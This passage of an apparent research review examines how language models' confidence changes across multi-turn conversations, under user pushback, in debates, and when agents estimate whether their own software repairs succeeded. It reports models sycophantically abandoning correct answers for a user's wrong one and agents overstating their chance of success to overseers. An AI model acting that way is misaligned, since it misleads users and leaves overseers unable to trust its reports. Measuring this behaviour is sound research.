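| Llama 8B, Twenty Questions, sampled confidence | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 70B, Twenty Questions, P(Sufficient) | 34.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 7B, Twenty Questions, P(Sufficient) | 63.1% | 13.2% |

Accuracy barely changed, so task difficulty can't explain these shifts. They are effects of format in a broad sense, since the summary removes the turns and also changes the wording and length of the clues. The direction of the shift also depends on the model and the signal. Stated confidence on cities rose for the larger Llama model and fell for the smaller one, so no single correction would convert confidence from one format to the other.

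In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that summaries improved the calibration of P(Sufficient) in larger models and worsened it in smaller ones. However, the appendix's Llama figures appear to have their labels swapped. For P(True) on cities, for example, the appendix lists an InfoECE of 0.66 for the 70B model, but the main results list 0.80 for that model and 0.67 for the 8B model. With the labels corrected, the summary worsened the InfoECE of Llama 70B's P(Sufficient) on Twenty Questions from 0.07 to 0.25 and improved Llama 8B's from 0.40 to 0.10. The results then fit a simpler explanation, that the summary lowered P(Sufficient), which helped where it had been too high and hurt where it had been about right.

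Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared formats on a task with a known correct probability. Seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters saw up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after $t$ flips with $n$ heads the correct probability of heads is

$$\frac{n+1}{t+2}$$

Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 67%. The models received the flips either as one list or as a series of messages. Both formats ended with the totals for heads and tails, so the last message always contained everything the model needed.

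The smaller models still gave visibly different probabilities in the two formats. Qwen 3B had the largest gap, with an average error of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten flips per message and 18 with all 100 in one message. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the problem was splitting the evidence into very short messages, not having several turns. The gap between formats was smaller in larger models, but these often became overconfident when the flips were uneven, giving predictions too close to 0% or 100%.

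Taking part in a conversation can also have a different effect from reading one. In another of their tests, models judged how urgent a patient's symptoms were. They either read the symptoms one at a time or discussed them with a simulated patient who reported them accurately. Five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a final probability 5 to 17 points lower after the discussion than after reading. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, the two largest, showed no clear difference. The simulated patient also reworded the symptoms, so the model's own replies may not be the only cause.

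### Follow-ups that add nothing

Users often ask a model to repeat or expand on an answer without telling it anything new. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 200 trivia questions, then asked it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.0%. Average stated confidence fell by 0.10, token confidence rose by 0.14, and P(True) rose by 0.007. The changes, including the drop in stated confidence, were nearly identical when the user instead confirmed that the answer was correct.

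Token confidence probably rises because the answer is already in the conversation, which makes its words easy to predict the second time. An overseer would be wrong to read the rise as growing evidence. Tran attributes the fall in stated confidence to the number of turns, but the follow-up "Again, briefly" lowered it by only 0.01, so the wording of the longer request probably matters too. The fall was specific to this model, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose. In four more models, P(True) never changed by more than 0.03 after the request to answer again, and token confidence rose in three of them.

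In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. After the model answered a question, the user sent four follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Between the first turn and the fifth, average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, no model's confidence changed.

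These results are weak evidence. Each model answered 15 questions in the multi-turn condition, and only five were open-ended, so Claude's fall in confidence was measured on five questions. One follow-up asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which encourages it to express doubt. Harshavardhan describes taking the confidence values from this follow-up, but it appeared only once in each conversation, so it is unclear how the study obtained values for both the first and the fifth turn.

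The calibration results are even less reliable. As a control, Harshavardhan asked each question five times, starting a new conversation each time. Gemini's ECE was 0.327 the first time and 0.005 the second. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that a continuing conversation prevents, but a model in a new conversation has no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot improve from one to the next. On repeated runs of *ConfidenceBench*, which uses far more questions, the ECE of Gemini 3.1 Pro varied by about 0.02.

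A more likely explanation is that the answers were marked differently. If a model states nearly 100% confidence every time, its ECE is about equal to the share of answers marked wrong. In the continuing conversation, Gemini's ECE over the five turns was 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333, which almost exactly matches 5, 3, 5, 1 and 5 wrong answers out of 15. The fall from 0.327 to 0.005 would likewise mean that five answers marked wrong the first time were marked right the second. The study included exactly five open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer.

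### Newer models and harder evidence

Developers' own reports don't provide the missing evidence. GPT-4's report was the last to include calibration curves, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026).

The largest test on recent models, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), turned published medical case reports into 1,050 cases with ten possible diagnoses each. The tested model receives one finding per turn, about 26 per case, and after each one it either waits or submits a final diagnosis. Three other models marked the turn at which the findings were first enough to identify one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. They read the tested model's probabilities for the ten diagnoses from a copy of the conversation, so that measuring confidence would not affect the rest of the original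 conversation.

The nine tested models included Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. In cases where they had not yet submitted an answer when the evidence became sufficient, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86 at that point. But they often submitted earlier, with far more confidence than their accuracy justified. Qwen3.8-27B submitted early in 37% of cases, and its expected calibration error at submission was 0.313. When the researchers blocked submissions until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

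Reasoning made this worse. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B submitted early in 94% of cases, its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, and its ECE rose to 0.744. The model answered with less evidence, which made its task harder, and its confidence did not fall enough to match. This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves calibration when the question is fixed.

Feng and colleagues also changed the order of the findings that came before the evidence was sufficient, which altered the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Some of this is reasonable, because a model that submits early has seen different findings in each order. But in cases that reached the sufficient point in both orders, the outcomes still often differed even though the probabilities were almost identical. Confidence tracked the evidence in these cases, but the decision to submit did not follow from it. Order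 can also affect confidence itself. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that token confidence fell and then recovered as observations accumulated, and that the order of the observations affected when it was lowest.

Accuracy does not always hold up as well as it did in the guessing games. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), models diagnosed psychiatric cases less accurately when the information arrived in sequence than when they had it all at once. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than smaller models such as Qwen3 32B. Models could commit to a diagnosis before seeing everything, so the drop reflects both the format and having less information.

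Current models can update probabilities very accurately when the evidence comes with numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and experiments with known probabilities, so that Bayes' rule gives the exact confidence a model should have in each family $\theta$ after result $y_k$:

$$p_k(\theta) \propto p(y_k \mid \theta)\; p_{k-1}(\theta)$$

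Suppose an item is equally likely to come from either of two families, and a test is positive for 90% of the first family and 30% of the second. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should raise the probability of the first family from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Models generally broke this rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated the probabilities in cases that have no exact formula.

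Such accuracy may not carry over to ordinary conversations, where the model has to judge for itself how strongly each message supports an answer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games with incomplete information. In early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. The models' updating got worse as the games went on.

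## What happens to confidence when someone disputes the answer?

When someone disputes a model's answer, some loss of confidence is reasonable, because that person may know the answer. The right amount depends on how reliable the person is. Ordinary conversations rarely reveal this, so nobody can calculate how far the model's confidence should fall. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, avoided this problem by stating an adviser's accuracy in the prompt.

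### An adviser of known accuracy

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B. The model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt included advice from a fictional language model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers set the adviser's accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100% and made it agree, disagree or give no answer. The second prompt either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Each of 2,000 questions went through all 36 combinations of these settings.

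Confidence here means token confidence, the probability of the option's letter after temperature scaling. The researchers tracked it for the option Gemma chose first, even when Gemma later switched. This rules out a change of answer as the source of a change in confidence, a possibility that complicates most other studies of disputed answers.

Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. It also made Gemma change its answer less often: the rate fell from 32.5% to 13.1% across all types of advice, and from 85.0% to 39.2% when the adviser disagreed. When Gemma was shown its first answer and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, it never changed that answer.

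For disagreement, Bayes' rule gives the correct new confidence. With $c$ for confidence in the first answer and $a$ for the adviser's accuracy, it is

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop 2.58 times as large in this example would take the model from 0.80 to about 0.37 and reverse its choice. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average over very different cases. If the adviser is always right, confidence should fall to zero, so the ratio can't exceed 1, and it must be above 2.58 in other cases.

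The formula also implies that, with two options, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. The table compares that rule with the point at which Gemma, with its first answer hidden, switched half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
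| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma still changed many answers that had fairly high confidence when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, even though the prompt included a note that such an adviser is guessing. Some of that switching is noise, since Gemma sometimes changed a hidden answer without any advice. Switching also dropped abruptly at the threshold, from nearly always just below it to a minority of cases just above it.

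Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence 1.095 times as far as it should have, compared with 2.58 times for opposing advice. Part of this difference comes from the probability scale, because a confidence of 0.80 can fall four times as far as it can rise. Log-odds have no such limit, and Gemma still overreacted to disagreement on that scale. Applying the same ratios to the example gives log-odds shifts of about 2.3 times the correct size for disagreement and 1.1 times for agreement.

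### Two errors that partly cancel

Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the value from Bayes' rule. In the table, positive numbers mean Gemma's confidence was too high, and negative numbers mean it was too low.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

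The last cell is the closest to normal use, because in an ordinary chat the model can see its earlier answer. Its error of 0.086 is small because two large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence. After subtracting that effect, the researchers estimated that the objection lowered confidence about twice as much as it should have. A stronger objection or a longer conversation could change either error, and the two would then no longer offset each other.

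The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the effect of showing the answer. The first was that Gemma just copied what it saw. On a task of picking the even number, it changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time when they had left it unchanged. The second was that the visible answer outweighed facts that Gemma had to recall from training. The effect persisted even when the prompt listed the latitudes of invented cities, so that Gemma didn't need to recall them.

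The effect disappeared when the visible answer was presented to Gemma as a different model's. Gemma changed its answer 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown. This agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turn. It fits less well with Khullar and colleagues' finding that naming a different author barely changed a model's ratings of code, so the label's importance probably depends on the task.

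Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were shown to them. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too, but this could not be measured for o1-preview because its token probabilities were not available. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions also predicted its behaviour on arithmetic. All of these language models date from 2024 or early 2025.

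### Calibration after pushback

Real users seldom state their accuracy. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang and colleagues tested replies closer to those in an ordinary argument. A model answered a factual question in a few words, and the user replied with one of eight kinds of message, chosen at random. These included "Are you certain about that?", "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." and a suggestion of a different, wrong answer. The researchers calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for the first and second turns. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

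| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.264 → 0.309 |
| Sampled confidence | 0.198 → 0.281 | 0.150 → 0.255 | 0.307 → 0.362 |
| Token confidence | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.102 → 0.155 |
| P(True) | 0.229 → 0.325 | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.257 → 0.274 |

Every signal became less well calibrated on these questions, but there were exceptions on the other two datasets. On one, the calibration of Gemma's stated confidence and P(True) improved slightly, and on science questions the calibration of Llama's sampled confidence improved from 0.330 to 0.301 (lower is better).

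These increases don't show how much the confidence itself moved. If persuasion changes a fifth of an overconfident model's answers from right to wrong and its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises by 0.20, about as much as Llama's did for stated confidence. ECE rises in that case because confidence doesn't fall along with accuracy. But token confidence sometimes rose as answers got worse. In 23.7% of the Llama conversations where it rose, the answer had gone from right to wrong.

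### Whether the user names another answer

Objections usually combine a claim that the model is wrong with the answer the user offers instead, and Tran separated the two. The table shows what happened when Qwen 2.5 7B received different replies after answering 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly.

| User's reply | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Change in stated confidence |
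|---|---|---|---|
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 | −0.16 |
| A wrong answer, no criticism | 77 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Criticism and a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | −0.17 |
| The right answer, no criticism | 10 | 57 | −0.08 |
| Criticism and the right answer | 15 | 65 | −0.15 |

Most of the right answers counted as lost in the last row are marking errors, because the model replaced one acceptable form of the answer with another. In the first row, the bare objection made the model lose 60% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones, so doubting a model is a risky way to test it. Naming a wrong answer politely did more damage than naming it with criticism, so the named answer has more influence than the criticism.

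Stated confidence fell by almost the same amount after criticism whether the user was right or wrong. It fell by 0.15 when the user was right and accuracy rose to 84.5%, and by 0.17 when the user was wrong and accuracy fell to 44.5%. P(True), by contrast, hardly changed on average when the user supplied the right answer but fell by 0.26 when the user supplied a wrong one. On questions where the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.845, so the model assigned a probability of 0.155 or less to the answer it was now giving.

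Token confidence rose slightly in both cases. The next table compares the three signals before and after criticism with a wrong answer.

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.564 → 0.729 |
| Token confidence | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.852 → 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 → 0.203 | 0.852 → 0.862 |

The improvement in stated confidence contradicts the result of Zhang and colleagues, who found that its ECE rose from 0.436 to 0.582 in the same model on the same dataset. The results probably differ because Tran's version of the question drew unusually low confidence from the start. The model stated 0.28 on average when 59% of its answers were right, and 0.10 after the criticism, when 44% were right. It was underconfident on average both times, and the gap grew from 0.31 to 0.34. The ECE still fell, apparently because the model's confidence was at first too low on some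 answers and too high on others, and afterwards too low on almost all of them. If a model starts out overconfident, as most do, the same loss of accuracy makes its calibration worse.

Tran had predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but reports that it did not. The table comes from exploratory work on one small model, and P(True) may be less robust in other settings. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the ECE of P(True) also rose for that model, though less than that of any other signal.

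Some models change their answers more selectively. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, lost only 8 right answers out of 200 questions when the user argued for a wrong one. When the user supplied the right answer, it fixed 50 wrong answers and lost no right ones.

### A probe trained on disputed conversations

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MTCal, averages the activations in the language model's last layer and passes them to a probe, a small network that outputs a confidence estimate. MTCal does not change the language model.

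ECE involves sorting answers into bins, so a network cannot be trained on it directly. The researchers instead sorted the responses at each turn $t$ into bins $k$ by token confidence and calculated the share of right answers in each. The probe then learned to match its output $c$ to that share. For a conversation of $T$ turns, its training error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(c_t - \mathrm{acc}_{t,k}\right)^2$$

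Training reduces the average of this error over all conversations. If answers with a token confidence of about 0.9 are right 85% of the time at the first turn and 55% of the time after an objection, the probe learns to output 0.85 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

On TriviaQA, MTCal's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.050 at the first turn to 0.023 at the second for Llama, and from 0.077 to 0.031 for Qwen. For a version trained without separating the turns, ECE on Qwen rose from 0.080 to 0.145, so the separation matters. Tran similarly found that a simpler probe trained only on Qwen's first answers did worse after persuasion, with ECE rising from 0.118 to 0.260 and AUROC falling from 0.848 to 0.649. A correction learned from undisputed answers therefore can't be assumed to work after a dispute.

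MTCal probably corrects the level of confidence more than it improves the ranking of answers. Its training target depends only on the turn and the token confidence, so recalibrating each turn separately might have much the same effect. Consistent with this, MTCal cut Llama's ECE on TriviaQA over all turns from 0.094 to 0.033, but its Brier score only from 0.222 to 0.200.

The probe worked almost as well on science questions and search queries after training on trivia alone. But those tests used the same eight kinds of message, so they don't show how well it would work on a new style of argument. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide.

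### When two models argue

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten leading models of the time debate policy questions over three rounds. After each round, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% at the end.

A policy debate has no right answer to check these ratings against. The researchers had AI judges pick winners, but the judges were unreliable and favoured the side opposing the motion, which won about 70% of the time. Overconfidence can be measured without the judges, because only one side can win. The two sides' ratings of their own chances should therefore add up to 100%, however uneven the debate. By the last round they added up to about 167% on average.

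Models rated their chances of winning lower when they debated a copy of themselves, but their ratings still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% over the debate. When the researchers told them the odds were even, their ratings started at 50% and rose to 57.1%. This information corrected the initial ratings and reduced the later increase without eliminating it. Both debaters had read each other's arguments by then, but good arguments on both sides cannot raise both sides' chances of winning.

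Bluffing doesn't seem to explain the high confidence ratings. In debates where the opponent could see them, the ratings rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, almost the same as the private ratings. Prompting the models to look for ways their own case could fail reduced the rise to about 3 percentage points.

A debater's chance of winning is different from the chance that a factual claim is true, and these debaters had to defend an assigned side. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) studies something closer to a factual dispute. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from DeepSeek, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When they disagreed, they exchanged arguments and could change their answers.

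Models that defended their answer after criticism did not lower their stated confidence, and those that changed their answer often became more confident in the new one than they had been in the old. Part of that rise was justified, because the debates corrected far more answers than they made wrong. Qwen's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%, and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%. But the models' initial confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and they changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident. The prompt also inflated the models' confidence by telling the first speaker to be self-confident.

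Disagreement can also lower a model's confidence. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), four models saw the answers of several peers. When a model revised its answer, its confidence fell more if the peers were unanimous than if they were split, even though unanimous peers led models to change their answers more often. This held whether the unanimous peers were correct or incorrect.

### Sycophancy measured as a shift in confidence

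Most tests of sycophancy count changed answers, which misses a model that keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it to please the user. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured such partial shifts in 18 models. They wrote about 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and removed any that contained new evidence. Two other language models then estimated how likely the user seemed to find the claim, $v$, and how likely the tested model's reply made it sound, $c$. For each claim, the researchers fitted

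$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \,\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ times 100. A score of 0 means the user's attitude makes no difference. With a score of 28, a user who seems 90% convinced instead of undecided would move a model from 50% to about 65%.

Among the flagship models of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored +1, GPT-5.6 Sol +7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 +28. All 18 models scored higher when the user, instead of discussing the claim, assigned a task that took it for granted, such as writing a leaflet. On those prompts, Fable 5 scored +19, GPT-5.6 Sol +18 and GLM-5.2 +70. The researchers kept only tasks where an accurate view of the claim mattered, so ordinary compliance doesn't fully explain the higher scores.

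These are the most recent models in any of the studies of pushback, and their low scores suggest that the leading ones now resist a user's opinion much better than small open models do. But in this test the model answers only once, after the user reveals an opinion, so the scores don't show how it reacts when someone disputes an answer it has already given. The scores also depend on which model wrote the prompts, varying by 8 to 22 points in conversation, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

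Training a model to be sycophantic does not necessarily harm its calibration on ordinary questions. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on other quiz questions. Despite the title, the model's expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A good calibration score on undisputed questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay calibrated when someone disputes its answers.

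Sycophancy may also be the wrong name for some of this behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards a claim whether or not the user is said to believe it, and more often side with an apparently reliable source than with the user when they conflict. On this view, models give too much weight to unsupported assertions in general. Kumaran and colleagues' results support this, because their model overreacted to another model's advice with no user to please. The view also implies that training models to resist users could make them ignore good evidence. Phi-4 is some evidence against this, since it resisted wrong answers and still accepted right ones.

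### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

The two effects Kumaran and colleagues describe explain much of the apparent contradiction. A model is more likely to keep its answer when that answer is visible to it, but an objection makes it more likely to change, so its behaviour depends on which effect is larger in a given conversation.

The same account explains a model's high confidence in the answer it has just adopted. With two options, any confidence the first one loses goes to the other. In the example of the 70%-accurate adviser, Bayes' rule gives the adviser's option 0.37, while the exaggerated update gives it 0.63. A model that yields too easily is therefore also too confident in its new answer, and no third bias is needed to explain this. Once the model has stated the new answer and can see it as its own, the first effect should make it less likely to switch again. The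 experiment did not test this prediction because it ended with the second answer.

When answers are free text, token confidence can also rise because the user has named the answer. This makes the answer easier to predict, as repetition does, whether or not it is right. P(True) is measured by separately asking the model whether the answer is true, which may be why it fell in Tran's test when token confidence did not. Stated confidence varies most between studies. It rose in Vamosi's debates, where the opponent gave reasons, and fell in Tran's conversations, where the user gave none. The reasons may explain the difference, since they gave the model evidence that a bare assertion does not, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

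Different kinds of objection also seem to affect the model through different internal mechanisms. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, picks up a user's stated opinion early and biases which answer the model retrieves. "Are you sure?" works through different heads, which suppress the model's original correct answer. This fits Tran's result that models move towards an answer the user names, while a bare objection leads them to abandon their own answer without pointing to a better one.

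Kumaran and colleagues found a close relationship between initial confidence and changes of mind, but they measured it on averages over groups of questions. It is much harder for an overseer to predict which individual answers a model will change. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models debated questions from a hard multiple-choice test. Those that later adopted a peer's answer without hearing any reasons had started with an average stated confidence of 96.7%, compared with 97.4% for those that kept their answers.

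## Can an agent tell whether it will succeed or has succeeded?

When a model works as an agent, often nobody is there to dispute the result. The person who assigned the job may see only a final report, so whether anyone checks the work can depend on the agent's estimate of its success.

### Why a whole task is harder to judge than an answer

A short answer makes one claim, but a task has many steps, and small risks add up. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of going right and a single slip ruins the job, the chance of success is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. But an agent can't estimate its chance of success just by multiplying its confidence in each step, because it can recover from many slips, for example by reading an error message and fixing the line that caused it. Other slips produce no error message and spoil all the work that depends on them. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang,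 Xiong and Wu, 2026) lists compounding errors, uncertainty from external tools and opaque failures as the problems that methods made for single answers cannot handle.

The agent may also never see the outcome. In the software benchmarks discussed here, a repair succeeds if it passes tests that the agent doesn't have. The agent can write its own tests, but these share its misunderstandings of the task.

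Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity of interest as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". For a model $M$, a task $t$ and the information $\mathcal{I}$ available at the time, it is

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on } M \text{ succeeds at } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Before the work, $\mathcal{I}$ is only the task and its surroundings. Afterwards it includes the result, so later estimates should be better.

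### The same 100 tasks before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average.

Separate instances of the same model rated the agent doing the repair, which did not rate itself. The researchers varied what these instances could see. Before the work, an instance saw the task description and the unrepaired code. During the work, it saw the attempt so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the patch, which is the finished set of changes, and could explore the repaired code. All the estimators had read-only access so they could not see test results.

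The ordinary review after the work asked the model for the probability that the patch was correct. The researchers also tried a version that told the model to look for bugs first. The table shows the average estimates.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
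| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In the ordinary reviews, the estimated chance of success was 2 to 3.5 times the true rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

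### Does seeing the finished patch help?

Each cell of the next table gives the AUROC and then the ECE.

| Method | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.37 |
| After, bug-finding review | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.24 |

In all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimator that saw only the task put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without outside documentation. The reviewer found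 the patch's logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

This advantage of earlier estimates is not established. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers find it suggestive that the difference has the same direction in all three models. But if timing had no effect, this would still happen about one time in four with three independent results, and these results are not independent because the models shared the same tasks.

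When they took the higher of the two estimates for each task, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the highest of any method for each model. This also counts against the idea that the patch only misleads, since the later estimate may contain information the earlier one lacks, though differences this small could also be noise.

### Falling confidence that carries no warning

All three models became less confident on average as they worked. Between the first and last checkpoints, confidence dropped on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". Confidence fell about equally on attempts that later succeeded and attempts that later failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. The drop would therefore do little to help an overseer identify failing attempts and stop them early.

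Claude's drop in confidence was slightly misleading, because it was larger on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Its AUROC fell from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of its drop in confidence on a given task did not significantly predict the outcome.

The falling estimates nevertheless improved calibration. GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 as its average estimate moved closer to its true success rate of 35%. GPT had become equally doubtful about everything, but an overseer who looked only at ECE would conclude that it had started to recognise its failures. Claude's average estimate fell too far, ending 10 points below its true success rate.

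### What the bug-finding prompt changes

An ordinary reviewer tends to list reasons why a patch looks right. Another failed patch was meant to include a new identifier in a book catalogue's search results. It added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still drop the field, and gave the patch 25%.

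Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review with this prompt took 23.4 steps instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

When most attempts fail, lowering every estimate will improve calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues separately measured how far the prompt lowered estimates for successful patches and for failed ones.

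| Model | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's confidence uniformly, so it added no information about individual patches. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding, but left their AUROC at 0.58. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have improved discrimination as well as calibration, but the gain in discrimination is not statistically significant for either model.

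Even the improved estimates from the bug-finding reviews had worse Brier scores than giving every patch the model's true success rate. That constant estimate would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the reviews scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

The prompt also made the models agree less. When predicting before they started work, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Some of this gain in accuracy is automatic, because most attempts fail and predicting failure more often is therefore right more often. Still, agreement among three optimistic models is poor evidence that a repair will work.

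### Do models favour their own patches?

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini also reviewed each other's patches. GPT rated its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, which looks like self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% on average compared with 72% for its own.

A simpler reading is that both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. Part of that gap is justified, because GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than the other model (35% against 22%). All four average ratings were well above the true success rates, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence.

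The own-answer effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found is also an unlikely cause, because the reviewers were fresh instances that received the patch as outside material. Moving the work out of the model's own turn therefore doesn't make its estimates trustworthy, although this experiment can't show whether they would have been even higher if the agent had rated its own patch.

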